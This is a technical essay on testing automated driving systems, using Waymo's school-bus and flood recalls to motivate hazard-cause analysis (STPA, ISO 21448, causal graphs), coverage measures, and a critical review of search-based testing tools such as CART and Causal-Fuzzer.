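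According to Waymo, the rule had not caused this behaviour before the August release. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the system passed 100 million miles in July, but those miles could not have tested how the old rule would work with predictions that did not yet exist.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first event that the company later linked to the defect. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report that a car, possibly the same one, had driven around a school bus in Atlanta, also on 22 September. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

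Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles, and on 10 December it filed the recall. It linked 12 citations and no collisions to the defect.

School districts counted more violations than that. Austin's had documented 19 by 20 November. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta. Nobody reported an injury in any of the school-bus cases.

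The August release may not explain all of these violations. Atlanta's count started in May 2025, three months before the release, and had reached nine by January 2026, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

Waymo's fleet also met stopped school buses often. Blad quotes the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with them every week. If so, something more specific than the presence of a stopped school bus must have triggered the failures. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of encounters, and in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus.

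### What happened after the correction

Peña told the San Antonio broadcaster KSAT that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this area (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). But Waymo had received its twentieth Austin citation of the school year by 1 December, two weeks after it finished installing the correction. By late January the district had counted 23 incidents.

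At least one of the later incidents came about differently. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent a remote assistance worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board. The board has not yet determined the probable cause. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

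Correcting the priority rule would not have prevented this, because the car had stopped and then acted on a wrong answer from the remote worker. Ten thousand successful trials of the corrected rule would not have revealed the problem unless some of them included the remote worker.

In 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's statement that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the correction. Austin's figures to January do not show such a majority, since 19 of its 23 incidents were known by 20 November. NHTSA was presumably counting other reports as well.

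Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but its value as evidence depends on how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in that time. Far fewer school buses run during the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it.

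When CBS News asked about the investigation in December, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record. None of the reported violations was a crash, so they would not have worsened that record.

The incidents show that a system with a good crash record can still have a cause of dangerous behaviour that testing has not revealed. They do not show that Waymo's crash figures are wrong, or that its cars are worse than human drivers around school buses. Waymo's recall report does not describe how the company tested the August release. The tests may have left out stopped school buses, or they may have included them without the circumstances that made a car calculate that it was in the way. In the second case, running more of the same tests would not have helped. The testers would have had to identify which existing rules used the new predictions, then build situations in which each rule could give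 the wrong answer.

### A flooded road

Waymo's other recall of this kind did not result from a recent update. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio and that no one was injured.

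The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and systems dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been present for most of Waymo's driverless miles before the recall. Driving on dry roads could not have revealed it, and the cars would have passed a test of whether their sensors could detect floodwater. On the day of the incident, Waymo began restricting the ODD as a first remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

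## Choosing scenarios by the causes of hazards

Waymo could have tested for the flooded road and the stopped school bus if somebody had listed in advance what might go wrong there. Engineers have several methods for producing such a list, most of which work backwards from the harm to the circumstances that could lead to it.

### Working back from the loss

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what carries them out and what information comes back. Third, they look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Fourth, they work out what could cause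 each unsafe command and what could stop a safe command from taking effect.

At the merge, the loss is death or injury, and the hazard is that the driverless car enters the main road without leaving enough room for the other car. The planning software gives the commands, the motor, brakes and steering carry them out, and the sensors report back. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

| How the command "go" can be unsafe | At the merge |
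|---|---|
| The planner does not give it when the car needs it | The car stays stopped with its nose in the main road |
| The planner gives it when it is dangerous | The car pulls out when the other car is too close |
| The planner gives it too early, too late or out of order | The car finds a safe gap but starts after the gap has shrunk |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The car stops accelerating halfway through the merge |

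The second row may occur because the sensors missed the other car or misjudged its speed, or because the planner overestimated the car's acceleration or applied the wrong priority rule. These are four of the five causes in the merge example. The fifth, late braking, comes from the last step of the analysis, because the planner gave the right command but the car did not carry it out in time.

STPA can find hazards that arise even when every part works as specified, and its control structure can include people. Waymo's remote assistance worker would appear in the control structure as a source of information for the planner, so the analysts would have to consider what the car does when the worker wrongly answers "No". STPA does not give probabilities, and it covers only the commands and feedback that the analysts included.

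*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) combines STPA with a conventional risk assessment and a model of how a hazardous state turns into a loss to generate tests for a T-junction. It reports 1,880 simulations with different speeds, road friction and times to collision. Evasive steering avoided 81% of the collisions and reduced the average impact speed from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone to 9.0 km/h.

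They also claim 100% coverage of hazards, unsafe control actions and the parameter space, against 1% or less for traditional methods, but the 100% includes only what they listed. Their three parameters could represent a hidden car only as a short time to collision, which would test the evasive manoeuvre but not whether the sensors find the car.

### The route from a circumstance to harm

ISO 21448 approaches the same problem by starting with the system's weaknesses. Its nine normative clauses include a systematic search for insufficiencies in the specification or implementation and for the conditions that trigger them, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) explains that testers turn a triggering condition into a test by combining it with an operational situation.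 For example, they can combine a wet road, which is a triggering condition, with a merge while another car approaches.

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how the rest of the system can compensate for an error. Glare can make a camera miss the vehicle in front. If the camera misses it for only one frame, the software that tracks objects over time will very likely fill the gap. Otherwise the car may fail to brake in time, and the outcome then depends on how close the vehicle in front is.

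A test can therefore end harmlessly for several reasons, and the tester needs to know which one applies. If the camera detected the other car throughout, the test did not exercise the weakness. If the camera lost the car and the tracking software recovered it, the test is evidence about the tracking software.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses a looser rule that a computer can apply. It classifies a simulated scenario as a triggering condition if running it exposes a functional gap that violates a safety constraint at any moment. This rule finds dangerous scenarios but does not identify which of their many circumstances mattered. An engineer can find out by rerunning the scenario and changing one circumstance at a time. If the car still crashes on a dry road but not after the engineer removes the hedge, the hedge was necessary for that crash and the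 wet road was not.

ISO's *Scenario based safety evaluation framework* (2022), usually called ISO 34502, provides a checklist for the search. It divides the circumstances that can disturb automated driving into three groups:

- Perception disturbances make it harder to sense the surroundings. A hedge, glare or heavy rain can do this.
- Traffic disturbances come from the road layout and from what other road users do, such as approaching unusually fast.
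- Vehicle-control disturbances act on the car's body or tyres, as a crosswind or a wet surface does.

The groups match the tasks of perceiving, planning and controlling, which de Gelder and colleagues describe as the standard's organising categories. Sorting a set of tests into these groups quickly shows what is missing. For example, the thousand merges on a dry road with a clear view contained only traffic disturbances.

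The groups are less useful for weaknesses inside the car. An unusual junction layout counts as a traffic disturbance, but none of the groups covers the wrong priority rule that the layout exposes, or brakes that respond late.

It also matters whether a circumstance would defeat even a perfect sensor or only a real one. In *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) distinguish sensors that are perfect within the limits of their technology from the imperfect sensors in actual cars. A hedge would block even a perfect camera's view, but glare blinds only real cameras. A simulation with idealised cameras could therefore include thousands of cars hidden behind hedges and never test for glare.

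### Separating causes from correlates

Many more factors accompany danger than cause it. *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, by Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, proposes a method for finding the causes, called criticality analysis. Criticality is the combined risk to everyone involved if a traffic situation continues. Analysts look for factors associated with higher criticality, called criticality phenomena, and then investigate which of them are causes.

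For the first step, Neurohr and colleagues report a study that searched GIDAS, a German database of reconstructed accidents. Its researchers, Babisch and colleagues, began with 166 candidate phenomena and could identify 116 of them in the records of urban accidents involving passenger cars. They estimated the risk associated with each phenomenon as a product:

risk = P(phenomenon) × P(accident | phenomenon) × P(severity | accident and phenomenon)

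The factors correspond to exposure, controllability and severity. An accident database contains no ordinary driving, so it cannot show how often drivers meet an obstructed view and nothing happens. By Bayes' rule, however, the first two factors together equal the share of accidents with the phenomenon multiplied by the overall accident rate, and both of those are available. Something obstructed the view in 22.9% of the accidents, 17.2% of those caused at least a serious injury, and the published figures imply about 825 injury accidents per billion kilometres. The result is

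0.229 × 825 × 0.172 ≈ 32.5

or about 33 accidents with at least a serious injury per billion kilometres. (The percentages fit a total of 12,997 accidents, the number in the study's chart, although the text gives 15,417.)

Obstructed views are associated with 189 injury accidents per billion kilometres, but they may cause fewer than that. The difference between association and cause is clearer for strong braking, which ranks first among all the phenomena at 476, ahead of intersections. Strong braking can cause a rear-end crash, but drivers mostly brake hard because something dangerous is already happening. A developer who allocated tests by this ranking would run too many tests of braking.

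An invented example shows how a causal graph deals with this. Suppose engineers record 2,000 merges and find that the car has to brake hard more often when a delivery van is standing nearby.

| | Hard braking with a van | Hard braking without a van |
|---|---|---|
| Busy hours | 80 of 800 merges (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Quiet hours | 4 of 200 (2%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| All hours | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |

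Overall, hard braking is more than twice as common when a van is present. But the van makes no difference within either the busy hours or the quiet hours. Vans come when the street is busy, and a busy street has more traffic to brake for. In a causal graph, one arrow runs from "busy hours" to "van" and another from "busy hours" to "hard braking". Together, the arrows form a back-door path, which connects the van to braking independently of any effect the van has.

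Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, apply a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to block these paths. It calculates what would happen if somebody placed the van there regardless of the hour:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, S = s) × P(S = s), summed over every value s

Here X is whether a van is present, Y is hard braking and S is the time of day. The term do(X = x) means setting X to x instead of observing it. Half the merges took place in busy hours, so the probability of hard braking is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6% whether X is set to a van or to no van. The van has no effect on hard braking, so the tests should vary the traffic instead.

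The calculation is reliable only if the graph is correct. S must block every back-door path and must not include anything that X affects. If the van did hide other cars, and the engineers also adjusted for how late the car detected them, they would remove the effect they were looking for. If the engineers overlook a common cause and leave its arrows out of the graph, a correlate can look like a cause.

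Koopmann and colleagues drew a large graph for low friction between tyres and road. They did not estimate the effect of low friction on criticality from recorded driving. To do so, engineers would have to measure nine other variables, including speed, tyre pressure, tyre temperature and the planned steering. They also assume that no other vehicle affects what the car does, so the graph does not apply to the merge. Adding other vehicles is possible, but would probably require a graph that represents the situation over time, because drivers react to each other.

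In a simulator, an engineer could place the van at random and compare the results. Koopmann and colleagues accept such experiments for measuring the effect of safety measures once the causal model is established, but they want real-world data to establish the model, because simulator validity remains an open problem. Most such experiments cannot be run on public roads, because deliberately creating a hazard such as black ice would be unjustifiable.

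Instead of adding tests for a confirmed cause, the developer can exclude it from the ODD, for example by not allowing the car to drive in freezing rain. Waymo similarly kept its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. After an exclusion, the tests have to show that the car recognises the excluded conditions.

### Causal diversity

Here, the causal diversity of a test set is the number of distinct routes to harm that it exercises. Two scenarios count as different if failures in them would lead to harm by different routes. This working definition is not standardised, and it differs from the diversity that de Gelder and colleagues describe, which measures how unlike two scenarios are.

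A route consists of a triggering condition, the weakness it sets off, the defences that fail to correct the error, and the resulting hazard. A white van and a blue van that block the same view count as one route if the colour makes no difference to the sensors. A car hidden behind a van and a car lost in glare count as two routes, although the planner receives no information about the car in either case. Edging forward could reveal the car behind the van, but would not help much against glare.

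The number of routes depends partly on how finely the engineers describe them. Listing every kind of hedge separately, for example, would inflate the count. A useful rule is to split a route only if the two versions could have different defects or need different corrections. Two developers' counts are comparable only if both used the same list.

A test should also count towards a route only if the recording shows that the triggering condition was present when the car had to decide. When the condition is a parked van, for example, the test should not count if the car had already passed the van by that point.

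### Dividing a hundred tests among five causes

Causal diversity does not determine how many tests each route should get. For the merge, the developer can begin by writing down where each route starts and what could still stop it:

| Cause | Triggering condition | Affected component | Remaining defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other car is hidden from view | A hedge or parked van at the corner | Sensors | Edging forward for a better view |
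| The other car's speed is misjudged | A car approaching unusually fast | Tracking software | Repeated measurements and a wider safety margin |
| The driverless car's acceleration is overestimated | A wet road | Planner's model of the car | Traction control, or braking by the other driver |
| The priority rule is wrong | An unusual junction layout | Planner's rules | A separate check for collisions |
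| The brakes respond late | A late decision to stop | Brakes | A second braking circuit |

The next table adds invented numbers. Exposure is how often the triggering condition occurs, and the third column is the chance that the car then fails despite its defences. The figures for hidden cars and wet roads match those in the earlier calculation of the pfs. A severity of 2 means that the collision is twice as bad as an ordinary one at this junction. The risk score is the product of exposure, chance of failure and severity, expressed per million merges.

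| Cause | Exposure per 1,000 merges | Chance of failure | Severity | Risk score | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden car | 10 | 1 in 50 | 1 | 200 | 51 |
| Misjudged speed | 5 | 1 in 100 | 2 | 100 | 25 |
| Overestimated acceleration | 40 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong priority rule | 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 | 50 | 13 |
| Late brakes | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

The brakes' share of the risk is far too small to justify a test, but they get one because every cause must have at least one. The other causes share the remaining 99 tests in proportion to their scores. Wet roads are four times as common as hidden cars but get only a fifth as many tests, because the car usually copes with wet roads.

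A hundred tests are still very few. If the true failure rate with a hidden car is 1 in 50, the car has a 36% chance of passing all 51 tests and a 51% chance of passing all 13 at the unusual junctions. The single brake test shows only that the brakes can work. For that cause, a brake rig would be a far better use of effort.

The developer also needs an estimate of the chance of failure for each cause before running the tests that measure it. The first division of tests can only be a guess, based on earlier versions or component tests, and early results should change it. When little is known about a cause, a pessimistic first guess makes sense. If the developer assumed that the priority rule was almost certainly right, the formula would allocate it almost no tests, and a mistake in it would stay undetected.

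### What different coverage measures count

A coverage measure divides the possible tests into units and counts how many units the tests have reached. The simplest unit is a cell, a small range of values for each parameter. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, give the basic ratio:

coverage = tests passed safely / minimum number of tests that the ODD requires

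Each test represents a group of similar scenarios. Small groups require an enormous number of tests, but a large group may include unsafe scenarios even if the tested one is safe. In some groups no safe result is possible, for instance because an obstacle appears too close for the system to stop, and somebody has to confirm that the danger is unavoidable.

Ten factors with four values each, such as four kinds of weather and four road surfaces, have 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. A tester can instead require that every pair of values from two different factors appear together in at least one test. There are 45 ways to choose two factors from ten, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 720 pairs. Each test covers 45 of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary, and 28 are enough.

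A standard design called an orthogonal array covers every pair of settings of the first five factors in 16 tests. If the other five factors copy these settings, so that factor 6 always matches factor 1, factor 7 matches factor 2, and so on, the same 16 tests cover every pair except those in which a factor and its copy have different settings. There are 12 ordered pairs of different settings. One additional test for each, with the first setting for all of the first five factors and the second for all of the others, covers the remaining pairs.

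A set of tests has t-way coverage if it includes every combination of values for every group of t factors. Covering all pairs is 2-way coverage. For t = 3 there are 7,680 combinations, and the 28 tests can include at most 3,360 of them. For t = 6 the tester would need at least 4,096 tests.

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, argue that tests of autonomous robots should cover the situations a robot can get into. Their example is a courier robot whose software distinguishes dry, wet and icy conditions. Tests that covered every part of that software, or every written requirement, could leave out snow, because the developers forgot it in both. A list of situations based on the robot's environment is more likely to include it.

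Coverage can be measured by what is present in a test or by what the robot actually encounters. A map with a hedge on it covers hedges in the first sense, but in the second sense the hedge counts only if it affected what the robot had to do. The second kind of coverage is harder to arrange because the tester must predict how the run will develop, but it is much better evidence. A computer could satisfy the first measure with easy tests that each contain one listed object.

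*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes a related measure that combines 21 driving behaviours with the conditions in the ODD. One planned use is to label a fleet's recordings, which could show, for example, that the fleet had merged often in daylight but rarely in rain.

| Unit that the measure counts | What it adds | What full coverage can still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter cells | Small changes in speed or distance | Any parameter that is not on the list |
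| t-way combinations | Factors that are dangerous together | Combinations of more than t factors |
| Situations | Conditions that the software's designers forgot | Different weaknesses within one situation |
| Causes | Different ways for the car to fail | Causes that nobody identified |

These measures complement each other because testers can use the causes of hazards to decide which parameters to list, then use combinations and cells to vary them.

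### How many factors have to combine

Covering pairs of factors makes sense only if most failures need no more than two factors. The best-known evidence comes from *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that examined failure reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. The share of failures that one or two factors could trigger ranged from 70% for the web server to 97% for the medical devices, and no failure needed more than six factors.

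If the same held for driverless cars, tests that covered every 6-way combination would be almost as good as testing everything. But Kuhn and colleagues limit that conclusion to cases where each factor has only a few separate values and the software's behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events. A merge meets neither condition, because speeds and distances vary continuously and what the car does next depends on what both cars have done so far.

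The NIST findings also may not apply to learned perception. The programs in the NIST study were conventional, and conventional software often fails when a few conditions in the code hold at once. A neural network that detects vehicles combines all the pixels of an image, and it may miss a car because of a particular mixture of shape, shadow and background that no list of factors describes. Its failures may still often follow simple factors such as darkness or rain, but testers need to measure this for each system because they cannot infer it from the NIST figures.

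In the German accident data, the median accident had six criticality phenomena, and 91% had at least three. Tests with one difficulty at a time and everything else ideal would therefore probably be unlike most real accidents. The data don't show that many factors are usually necessary for an accident, because most of these phenomena may simply have been present, like the van in the busy street.

For a driverless car, then, covering all pairs is a cheap minimum. It is a poor reason to stop testing.

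### Where the method breaks down

The most serious weakness is that nobody can test for a cause they have not thought of. Neurohr and colleagues do not claim that a complete catalogue is possible. They assume that the relevant phenomena are manageable in number and leave traces in the available data. They report signs of saturation, the point at which more data and expert knowledge stop revealing new phenomena.

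Saturation is good evidence that a particular kind of search has found what it can, but weaker evidence that little remains to be found, because that kind of search may be unable to find some hazards. Accident records leave out near misses and situations that people handle easily but an automated car might not. A human driver rarely mistakes a waiting school bus for a vehicle that needs the road cleared, so no amount of human accident data would have revealed Waymo's defect.

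Different teams can also overlook the same thing. Alexander and colleagues note that testers often share the programmers' wrong assumptions, so their tests miss the resulting faults. They think testers can reduce this risk by describing the world first and deriving tests from that description. As a later safeguard, ISO 21448 requires developers to monitor vehicles in use. Monitoring revealed Waymo's school-bus problem only after the cars had driven past the buses.

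Another difficulty is deciding where one value ends and the next begins. Koopmann and colleagues quote an American definition of heavy rain that begins at 7.6 mm an hour and a German one that begins at 10 mm. A test at 8 mm would count as heavy rain only under the American definition.

The values chosen to represent a range can hide a defect. The car that ignores all traffic collides when the other car starts between 65 and 95 metres from the merge point. It passes every test if the tester uses starting distances of 50, 100, 150 and 200 metres, but fails one of the four if the distances are 20, 80, 140 and 200 metres. Using a single value to represent a range assumes that the system behaves the same way throughout it, which Alexander and colleagues call the uniformity hypothesis. They want a theory that justifies the ranges, and suggest adding deliberate mistakes to the software to see whether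 the tests find them. Picking a new random value within each range for every run also helps, because repeated runs then don't keep missing the same values.

Causes can also interact. Suppose the car usually copes with a hidden car or a wet road alone, but fails half the time when it meets both. With the earlier frequencies of 1% and 4%, the two occur together in 1 of every 2,500 merges if they are independent. The extra failures would add 0.0002 to the pfs, as much as hidden cars do alone. If each of the hundred tests contained only one cause, none could reveal these failures.

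Such overlaps are common in accidents involving human drivers. Among those with an obstructed view and at least a serious injury, almost half also involved another road user violating the right of way. Five causes form only ten pairs, so the developer could set aside a few tests for each pair. If the first cause makes the car stop early, the second never affects it, so the tester has to check the recording before counting the pair as tested.

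### What standards and regulations require

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, an approval authority or a contract makes them binding. ISO 21448 requires developers to search for triggering conditions and has no fixed catalogue that every car must pass. In 2023, Neurohr and colleagues called compliance with ISO 21448 a "definite regulatory requirement". ISO 34502 describes how to build and use scenarios. Its benchmark is what a competent and careful human driver could have foreseen and prevented.

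The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, include a minimum list of traffic scenarios, such as changing lanes, turning and crossing, which apply where they are relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). The manufacturer must also derive further scenarios from the ODD. Because the list is organised mainly by manoeuvre, a developer could include every entry and still test few of the causes of a dangerous merge. A table of causes would be most useful for deriving the further scenarios.

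The shared validation method in the global regulations of June 2026 grew out of UN work called the New Assessment/Test Method. According to de Gelder and colleagues, that work emphasizes that scenarios should cover the ODD and represent real conditions. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so a new model goes on sale without a federal approval stage in which an official would check a scenario catalogue.

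## Search methods for finding different failures, and how well they work

A developer can use a table of causes to decide which kinds of scenario to test, but each kind contains thousands of concrete scenarios, and a detailed simulator can take several minutes to run one. In search-based testing, a program chooses which scenarios to run. It generates a scenario, simulates it and scores how close the car came to a failure, then changes the scenario and simulates it again. If the car came closer to a failure, the program keeps the change and continues from the new scenario.

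In the merge, the program could alter the other car's starting distance. The score could be how far that car is from the merge point when the driverless car gets there, with lower scores being more dangerous. The driverless car that ignores all traffic reaches the merge point after 4 seconds. If the other car starts 120 metres away at 20 metres per second, it then has 40 metres left to go. Starting it at 105 metres cuts this to 25, so the program keeps the change. Moving the start another 15 metres closer, to 90 metres, puts it inside the failure region, and the cars collide.

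The score keeps improving until the other car starts at 80 metres, a distance that makes both cars reach the merge point together. If the program runs for another hundred rounds, it may report a hundred collisions from starting distances near 80 metres, all caused by the same defect. Researchers have tried several ways to make a search find different failures, but they disagree on what counts as different.

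### CART: predicting tests before running them

In *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues (2024) present CART, a search method that uses a causal model to predict the results of many tests and simulates only the most promising ones. They tried it on Pylot, a research driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Choosing a test took about seven seconds, and simulating it took about nine minutes.

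Each test has 16 inputs, such as the road type, the weather, the car's target speed and whether a two-wheeled vehicle is ahead. The outputs measure six requirements. The car should stay near the centre of its lane, keep clear of vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects, obey traffic rules and reach its destination in time. CART works as follows:

1. It starts from a database of tests that somebody has already run. An algorithm looks for statistical dependence among the inputs and outputs and draws a causal graph. Other software fits equations that predict each variable from its causes.
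2. CART takes the six best-scoring tests so far and chooses one input to change in each. Half the time it chooses the input with the most arrows to the outputs, and otherwise it chooses at random.
3. For every possible value of that input, it estimates the outputs under do(input = value), the same operation that separated the delivery van from the busy street. For example, it may estimate how far the car would stray from the lane centre if its target speed were 40 km/h.
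4. For each of the six tests, it simulates only the candidate with the best predicted score. It adds the results to the database, redraws the graph and starts again.

The score is an average over the requirements:

score = (1/k) × Σ (1 − m(y)), summed over k requirements

Here m(y) rescales each output so that lower values are closer to a violation. In the adaptive version, k counts only the requirements that no test has violated yet, so once CART finds a violation of one requirement, it searches for violations of the others. The fixed version always counts all six requirements, which favours finding as many violations as possible.

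Giamattei and colleagues use the causal graph to avoid mistaking a correlate for a cause. For example, the target speed may correlate with how well the car keeps to its lane only because the road type affects both. This mistake is a danger with recorded driving, but a tester who sets the speed and the road type independently in a simulator avoids it. A causal graph should therefore help most when the database comes from ordinary traffic or from earlier searches that favoured certain combinations.

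If the graph is wrong, CART may not run the tests that would reveal failures. For example, if the graph has no path from rain to the distance from other vehicles, CART would predict that rain doesn't affect that distance and would not favor rainy scenarios. If the graph leaves out a common cause, CART may waste simulations on changing an input that accompanies failures without causing them. It won't report failures that didn't occur, because it simulates every test it selects. It also chooses inputs at random half the time, which limits the effect of errors in the graph. Engineers can correct the graph by hand, but Giamattei and colleagues used the automatically generated graph without correcting it in their experiments.

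Each method ran 20 times, for two hours each time. Based on the reported totals, a run included only 11 or 12 tests on average. Starting from a database of 39 tests, CART with the adaptive score typically found violations of two of the six requirements, and the difference from random testing was not statistically significant. Starting from 100 tests, it typically found violations of three, which was significantly better than random testing. Its advantage over SAMOTA, a search method that makes its predictions with ordinary machine learning and also started from 100 tests, was not quite significant (p = 0.055).

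The larger database takes a long time to build if the developer does not already have one. At nine minutes each, a hundred tests take 15 hours, which the two-hour limit did not include. Random testing did not get those extra 15 hours, in which it could have run about a hundred more tests.

CART did better at finding violations when repeating earlier ones did not matter. With the fixed score, it found an average of 13.7 violations per run when it started with 100 tests and 11.0 when it started with 39, both significantly more than the 5.3 for random testing. But in almost all the violations from the 100-test version, the car either failed to reach its destination in time or came too close to another vehicle. That version's tests were also significantly less varied than SAMOTA's.

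After learning from 50 tests, the causal model predicted the scores of other tests with an error of 5% to 6%, compared with about 15% for SAMOTA's model. But SAMOTA's model was slightly better at ranking the tests, and a search that simulates only its top candidate depends heavily on the ranking.

Repeated violations can still help engineers find a cause. Giamattei and colleagues list ten tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle, and nine of them included a two-wheeled vehicle nearby. They suggest that Pylot may be poor at detecting two-wheelers, and that the tenth test may point to another fault. An engineer could check this by rerunning the nine tests with a car in place of the two-wheeler. An engineer who had seen only one of the ten failures would have had little reason to suspect two-wheelers.

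### Causal-Fuzzer: searching for new causal relationships

CART learns one graph from all its tests. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, instead learn a separate graph from each simulated run and use it to judge whether the run was different from earlier ones. They call their method Causal-Fuzzer. (Fuzzing means automatically altering a program's inputs to make it fail.)

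The graph has 39 variables, each either 0 or 1 at every moment of the run. The method divides the area around the driverless car into 32 zones (eight directions at four distances) and uses one variable per zone to record whether it contains a vehicle. Five more variables record whether the driverless car is accelerating, slowing down, turning left, turning right or holding its course. The last two record whether the driverless car caused a collision and whether another vehicle caused one.

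An algorithm called LiNGAM estimates the arrows from equations of this form:

xᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ + eᵢ

The weight wᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from variable j to variable i, and eᵢ is random noise. LiNGAM assumes that causes add up linearly, that the arrows form no loops, and that the noise terms are independent and follow continuous, non-Gaussian distributions. Variables that can only be 0 or 1 violate the continuous-noise assumption, which is a reason to doubt individual arrows.

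Causal-Fuzzer first uses the graph to decide which vehicle to alter. It scores each vehicle by adding up the weights of the arrows leaving each zone, then averaging these totals over the zones the vehicle occupied during the run. In one example, an oncoming car scored 0.04 and a car in the adjacent lane scored 0.73. Half the time, Causal-Fuzzer alters vehicles at random. Otherwise, it alters each one with a probability proportional to its score, so in this example the probability is about 5% for the oncoming car and 95% for the other.

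It then uses the graph of the new run to decide whether to keep the scenario for further changes. It keeps a scenario if the run ends in a violation or if the graph has a new pattern of arrows leading to a violation. It also keeps a scenario if the arrows from scene to action differ enough from those in earlier runs and the car came closer to a violation than before.

In Causal-Fuzzer, a wrong graph could direct the alterations towards vehicles that don't matter, as in CART. It could also make a repeated failure look new, because one false arrow is enough to produce a new combination.

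Tang and colleagues checked 200 graphs and found that they fitted the recorded data well. The estimates also stayed stable when they removed some of the data or added an artificial common cause with random values. These checks help detect fragile estimates, but adding a random variable cannot reveal a real common cause that the graph leaves out. The speeds of the other vehicles, for instance, are not among the 39 variables.

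### How many of the failures were different

Tang and colleagues tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source autopilot, in the LGSVL simulator. They used four driving tasks: following a lane, changing lanes, going straight through a junction without traffic lights, and turning left at one. Each method ran twice on each task, for 10 hours each time. The averages were:

| Method | Violations | Distinct combinations of scene, action and violation | Violations per combination |
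|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 7.5 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| DoppelTest | 42.4 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 12.9 | 7.6 |

The figures 98.4 and 42.4 count every violation, including repeats, although the abstract presents them as showing a greater diversity of violations. The evidence about diversity is the number of combinations, 12.9 against 6.8. Tang and colleagues also report a 134% increase in diversity over the best baseline. That figure compares Causal-Fuzzer with DoppelTest, which found the most violations of the three baselines but the fewest combinations. The increase over AV-Fuzzer, which found the most combinations of the three, is 91%.

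Random testing does surprisingly well on the number of different combinations found (third column). AV-Fuzzer found almost five times as many violations as random testing, but only about a fifth more combinations. In three of the four tasks, every violation that random testing found involved a different combination.

Causal-Fuzzer's lead in combinations is also less certain than it looks, because there were only two runs per task and the researchers report no significance test. More importantly, the evaluation counts new combinations, which Causal-Fuzzer searches for and the other methods do not. An independent measure would be better, such as the number of separate defects that engineers had to correct before the recorded failures stopped.

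The number of combinations also may not match the number of causes. Suppose that in the merge, a hedge hides the other car in one run and the software misjudges that car's speed in another. If the other car is in the same zones and the driverless car accelerates both times, the two collisions can count as one combination, although the engineers would have to correct different parts of the system. Conversely, a driverless car that overestimates its own acceleration might hit cars coming from the left and cars coming from the right, giving two combinations with one cause.

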